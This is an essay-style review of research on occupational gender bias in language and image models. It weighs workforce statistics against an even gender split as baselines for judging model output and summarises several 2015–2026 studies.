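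Their experiments measured sentiment, not links between gender and occupation, so they do not show that the 2023 scores are wrong. Markedness could still affect those scores. If writers specify "the women" more readily than "the men" when they describe a group of workers, a model would favour female nouns in front of almost any occupation. That would fit only part of RoBERTa's results, because RoBERTa also labelled the singular forms female. Those labels should depend mostly on the pronouns "she" and "he", and a writer has to choose one of them whether or not the person's gender is unusual for the job.

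The wording of the task also matters for newer models. In *Ableism, Ageism, Gender, and Nationality bias in Norwegian and Multilingual Language Models*, Sjåvik and Touileb (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, Norwegian sentences with a gap and a choice of a positive, a negative or a neutral word or phrase to fill it. The models had to pick a trait for a person in some sentences and a person for a trait in others. The researchers checked whether sentences about women were associated with positive answers.

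Two of twelve settings showed a significant link when the prompt had no example, and all but three did when it included a single worked example. The links without an example were also very weak. GPT-4's was 0.061 on a scale from −1 to 1. NorMistral's link of 0.035 was significant while NB-BERT_Large's, at 0.034 in the other type of sentence, was not, probably because NB-BERT_Large had fewer usable answers. The number of significant results is therefore a poor measure of how biased each model is.

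Sjåvik and Touileb also measured how closely a model's answers followed the tone of the sentence. When NB-BERT_Large had to choose a trait, a positive sentence about a man made a positive answer 17.95 percentage points more likely than a negative sentence did. For women the difference was 8.57 points. They judged this model the most biased of the four Norwegian models they tested. In 2023 the same model had the highest descriptive score of any Norwegian model, so matching the workforce more closely did not mean that it treated women and men more evenly in other sentences.

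## Should a model match the workforce or an ideal of balance?

Touileb and colleagues argue for using both standards. They accept that equality between women and men is crucial for certain applications, but argue that a realistic description of society must include gender differences between occupations. National statistics offer a "reliable ground truth" for checking whether a model reflects those differences. They conclude that reporting both assessments gives a broader picture of how a model represents women and men.

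This conclusion is modest and hard to dispute, since two measurements are more informative than one. However, the researchers do not rank the standards or say when each should apply. NB-BERT has the higher normative score and NB-BERT_Large has the higher descriptive score, so the argument gives a developer no reason to prefer either model.

Their 2022 nurse example comes closest to a rule for choosing between the two. A model that links nursing with women may be harmless until a system uses that association to reject male applicants, so the harm depends on how people use the model.

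Neither score would detect this harm. A model that makes the association gets a higher descriptive score and a lower normative one, but the normative ideal is an even split, which a fair employer would not aim for either. If 90 women and 10 men, all equally qualified, applied for ten nursing jobs, hiring five women and five men would give each man nine times the chance of each woman. The male applicant needs a system that ignores his gender, and researchers can test for that by changing the gender on an otherwise identical application.

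Touileb and colleagues also conceded in 2022 that a descriptive assessment does nothing to reduce representational harms such as stereotyping. A model could match the official figures perfectly and still reinforce the idea that nursing is women's work. They still expected the assessment to be useful because it shows which occupations a model misrepresents and helps people choose a model for a particular purpose.

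Blodgett and colleagues consider representational harms serious in their own right. They criticise papers that justify measuring stereotypes by pointing to later effects, such as biased CV screening, without measuring those effects. The nurse example is open to this criticism, since neither study tested a hiring system.

### What a sentence completion leaves unsaid

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, divide fairness tests into three types. Descriptive tests cover facts about the world, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. Normative tests cover what should happen, such as who should get a loan, and their designers have to state the values behind the preferred answer. Correlation tests record associations, for instance by comparing how a model continues "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". These prompts don't specify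 whether the model should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. More than half of the 37 fairness benchmarks Wang and colleagues reviewed were correlation tests.

Under this classification, the normative and descriptive scores both come from a correlation test, despite their names. Completing "[Hidden word] works as a nurse" doesn't require a model to estimate how many nurses are women or to judge who should become one.

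Wang and colleagues accept that the designers of such a test can choose its baseline. Using two named baselines makes the meaning of each score clear, which is better than assuming equality without saying so. In *Assessing Gender Bias in LLMs*, Bas (2024) compared five models with human perceptions, US labour statistics and an even split. All five differed significantly from the even split and were closer to the labour statistics.

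Choosing the workforce or gender balance as the baseline affects only how researchers interpret the output, because the model receives the same prompt either way. A model that favours "she" in the nurse sentence is neither making a factual error nor recommending that women become nurses. A low score against either baseline is therefore a reason to investigate further, and Wang and colleagues think researchers should use correlation tests in the same way.

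The masked models of 2023 fill in blanks and do not follow instructions, so researchers had little choice in how to test them. Newer models can be questioned directly. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which call for treating two groups differently and half for treating them alike. They measured how often a model recognised a relevant difference and how well it avoided unjustified distinctions. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on older fairness benchmarks but seldom more than 0.75 on these measures, where random guessing would give about 0.33.

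Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences between groups. In one case, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, then denied it when the prompt asked for fairness. This supports Touileb and colleagues' case for a factual standard, because a test that rewarded only equal treatment could count the incorrect answer as an improvement.

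### Accuracy and even answers

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, prove that there is a trade-off between factual accuracy and evenly distributed answers. Suppose a question has k possible answers and a model gives the correct one a proportion a of the time. They measure evenness by entropy, scaled so that 0 means the model always gives the same answer and 1 means it gives all answers equally often. For a given accuracy, the answers are most even when the wrong ones share the remaining 1 − a equally. Evenness therefore cannot exceed

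g(a) = −[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With two possible answers, "women" and "men", the highest possible evenness is 1 at 50% accuracy, 0.81 at 75%, 0.47 at 90%, and 0 at 100%.

This formula does not apply directly to the 2023 scores, because Huang and colleagues ask questions with a single correct answer, such as which gender has the higher poverty rate, whereas employment figures are shares. A model that gives women 80% of the probability for an occupation that is 80% female is exactly right, but its evenness is 0.72. If an occupation has equal numbers of women and men, the two standards do not conflict. With single-answer questions and employment shares alike, the conflict arises when researchers judge the same output by both standards.

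Huang and colleagues also tested whether models could do well on both facts and fairness when each was tested with different questions. For 19 US statistics on subjects such as income, crime and health, they asked six language models which group had the highest or lowest value. They then described everyday situations, such as a security guard deciding which of four people was least likely to have shoplifted. Here they wanted the models to favour no group, because a group's average should not decide how someone judges an individual.

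On gender, the models answered 84–97% of the factual questions correctly and scored 98–99 out of 100 for fairness in the everyday situations. On race, they scored 96–98 for fairness but answered only 40–55% of the factual questions correctly. GPT-4o had the best overall average.

However, the fairness score can overstate how fair a model is. It combines evenness with whether a model's answers change between "highest" and "lowest" questions, so a model that always chose men would get a perfect score. The models were also less neutral when the prompt first stated which gender had the highest rate of something. They chose a person of that gender as the most likely to fit the description 66–70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A hiring system that receives statistics about nurses along with an application could make the same mistake.

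Even so, these results weaken the idea that developers must choose between facts and fairness. A model can correctly state that most nurses are women and still assess a male applicant on his merits. The choice is harder when a prompt asks for neither a fact nor a decision, such as a request for a story about a nurse. Sometimes the system can leave the choice to the user. Wang and colleagues give the example of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor", which does not specify gender, so a translation system can offer both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor".

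### Official figures as a baseline

Researchers faced the same choice with image search before language models became common. *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (Kay, Matuszek and Munson, 2015) compared Google's top 100 images for each of 45 occupations with US employment figures. The images slightly exaggerated existing gender differences and showed somewhat too few women. In an occupation with equal numbers of women and men, about 45% of the people pictured would be women.

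*Generating the Modal Worker* (Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) credits Kay and colleagues with three models of representation. The output matches the workforce's shares in the reality model, exaggerates the differences between groups in the stereotype model, and shows each group equally in the balanced model. Touileb and colleagues' descriptive score corresponds to the reality model, and their normative score to the balanced model. They have no score for the stereotype model because their descriptive measure cannot detect exaggeration.

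When Kay and colleagues changed the share of women in image search results, people's estimates of the real share moved by about 7% on average. If people learn from such images who does which job, a system that copies today's workforce may help to preserve it. But the effect was small, and the experiment measured people's estimates, not their career choices. Kay and colleagues took no position on whether designers should correct for inequality.

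Van der Linden and colleagues call US labour statistics a descriptive baseline, not an ideal, because matching them can make existing inequalities look natural. They also reject the idea that any departure from the statistics is harmful. For example, showing more women in high-status professions than work there today could be aspirational. On this view, official figures can be called "ground truth" about who holds which job, but the term is too strong for what a language model should write.

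### What newer models do

Van der Linden and colleagues generated more than 1.5 million fictional workers with GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. They asked for a profile of someone in each of 41 US occupations, without specifying gender. For each occupation they collected 10,000 profiles per model, or 1,000 from DeepSeek.

The models usually portrayed an occupation as dominated by one gender. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of profiles the same gender, and Gemini gave 89%. On an entropy scale where 1 is an even split, the four models averaged between 0.15 and 0.45, compared with 0.66 for the real workforce.

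In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (16%), the dominant gender was the opposite of the real majority. In 20 of these reversals, the model produced mostly women. Women make up 23% of chefs in the US figures, but all four models produced mostly female chefs. Gemini had the most reversals. Women made up 85% of its software developers, compared with 20% of real ones.

The evidence that the models concentrated on one gender is much firmer than the evidence on whether they showed too many women overall. Van der Linden and colleagues report that women's share, averaged across occupations, was modestly above the official figures. But their pooled regression puts it 6.1 points below the official share at the median occupation, while the separate regressions for three of the four models put it 7 to 11 points above.

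Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, studied how such a skew develops in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has released versions from each stage of training. The base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training then tunes it to follow instructions and behave as its makers want. In OLMo 3, this involves training on example answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks whose results software can check.

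The researchers asked for short stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' gender, and used another model to classify the gender of each character. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. Odds are the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man, so multiplying them by 3.14 raises a 50% share of women to about 76%.

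The share of women exceeded the US figures in all but the most male-dominated occupations, and the gap widened with each stage. The base model already gave women more than their real share in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied, so post-training did not create the whole gap. By contrast, *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that the base version of OLMo 7B, an earlier model in the same family, closely followed the gender shares in its training text.

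Gadhia and colleagues could not attribute the increase to the examples used in the first stage of post-training. Female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in those examples, and mentions of the 15 occupations mostly referred to men.

There is good evidence for an increase over the base model, but the differences between the later stages are less certain because their confidence intervals overlap widely. Some of the first increase may come from the wording of the prompts, since the base model continued a first-person description while the later versions received an instruction to write about someone. The study covers only one model family, and the researchers chose the 15 occupations partly on the basis of the base model's answers. They treat the US figures as a reference point, not a target.

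### Why leaving the official figures is not reaching balance

A model can move away from the workforce without getting closer to an even split. Women make up 20% of real software developers, 30 points below an even split, but 85% of those in Gemini's output, 35 points above it. Gemini is therefore further from balance than the workforce is. This occupation would fail both of Touileb and colleagues' tests, as many occupations did in their results.

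The OLMo 3 result shows why having more female characters overall cannot solve the problem. Gadhia and colleagues' regression estimates a single change in the odds for all occupations. The table applies their final figure of 3.14 to four invented starting points.

| Women in the base model's output | Women after post-training |
|---|---|
| 5% | 14% |
| 24% | 50% |
| 50% | 76% |
| 90% | 97% |

Only the occupation that starts at 24% becomes balanced. The already balanced one becomes mostly female, and the one with a strong female majority becomes even more skewed. The order of the occupations stays the same, so the model still links some jobs with women much more than others. In the actual study, secretaries remained far more likely than carpenters to be women.

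Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found a similar pattern in ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Women made up at least 80% of the main characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in five. The researchers ranked the occupations by gender share and compared each model's ranking with rankings based on US employment figures and on people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the ratings than to the employment figures, although the difference was small for some, including GPT-4o. The ratings date from 2003, so they may not reflect current stereotypes.

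An even total can also hide imbalance within occupations. If a model made every worker female in half of all occupations and male in the other half, women would make up 50% of its characters. The normative score has an advantage here because it checks each occupation separately, so this model would score zero.

Models can be balanced in one respect and skewed in another. Van der Linden and colleagues found that three of their four models typically gave women and men in the same occupation identical salaries, while the median gap in the US figures was $7,592 in men's favour. But the same models made most occupations almost entirely male or female.

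Image generators can underrepresent women relative to the workforce. Women make up 48% of scientists in the US figures, but *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) reports that they made up only 1–18% of the scientists in the generators' images. The two standards agree for this occupation, since a generator that matched the workforce would also be nearly balanced.
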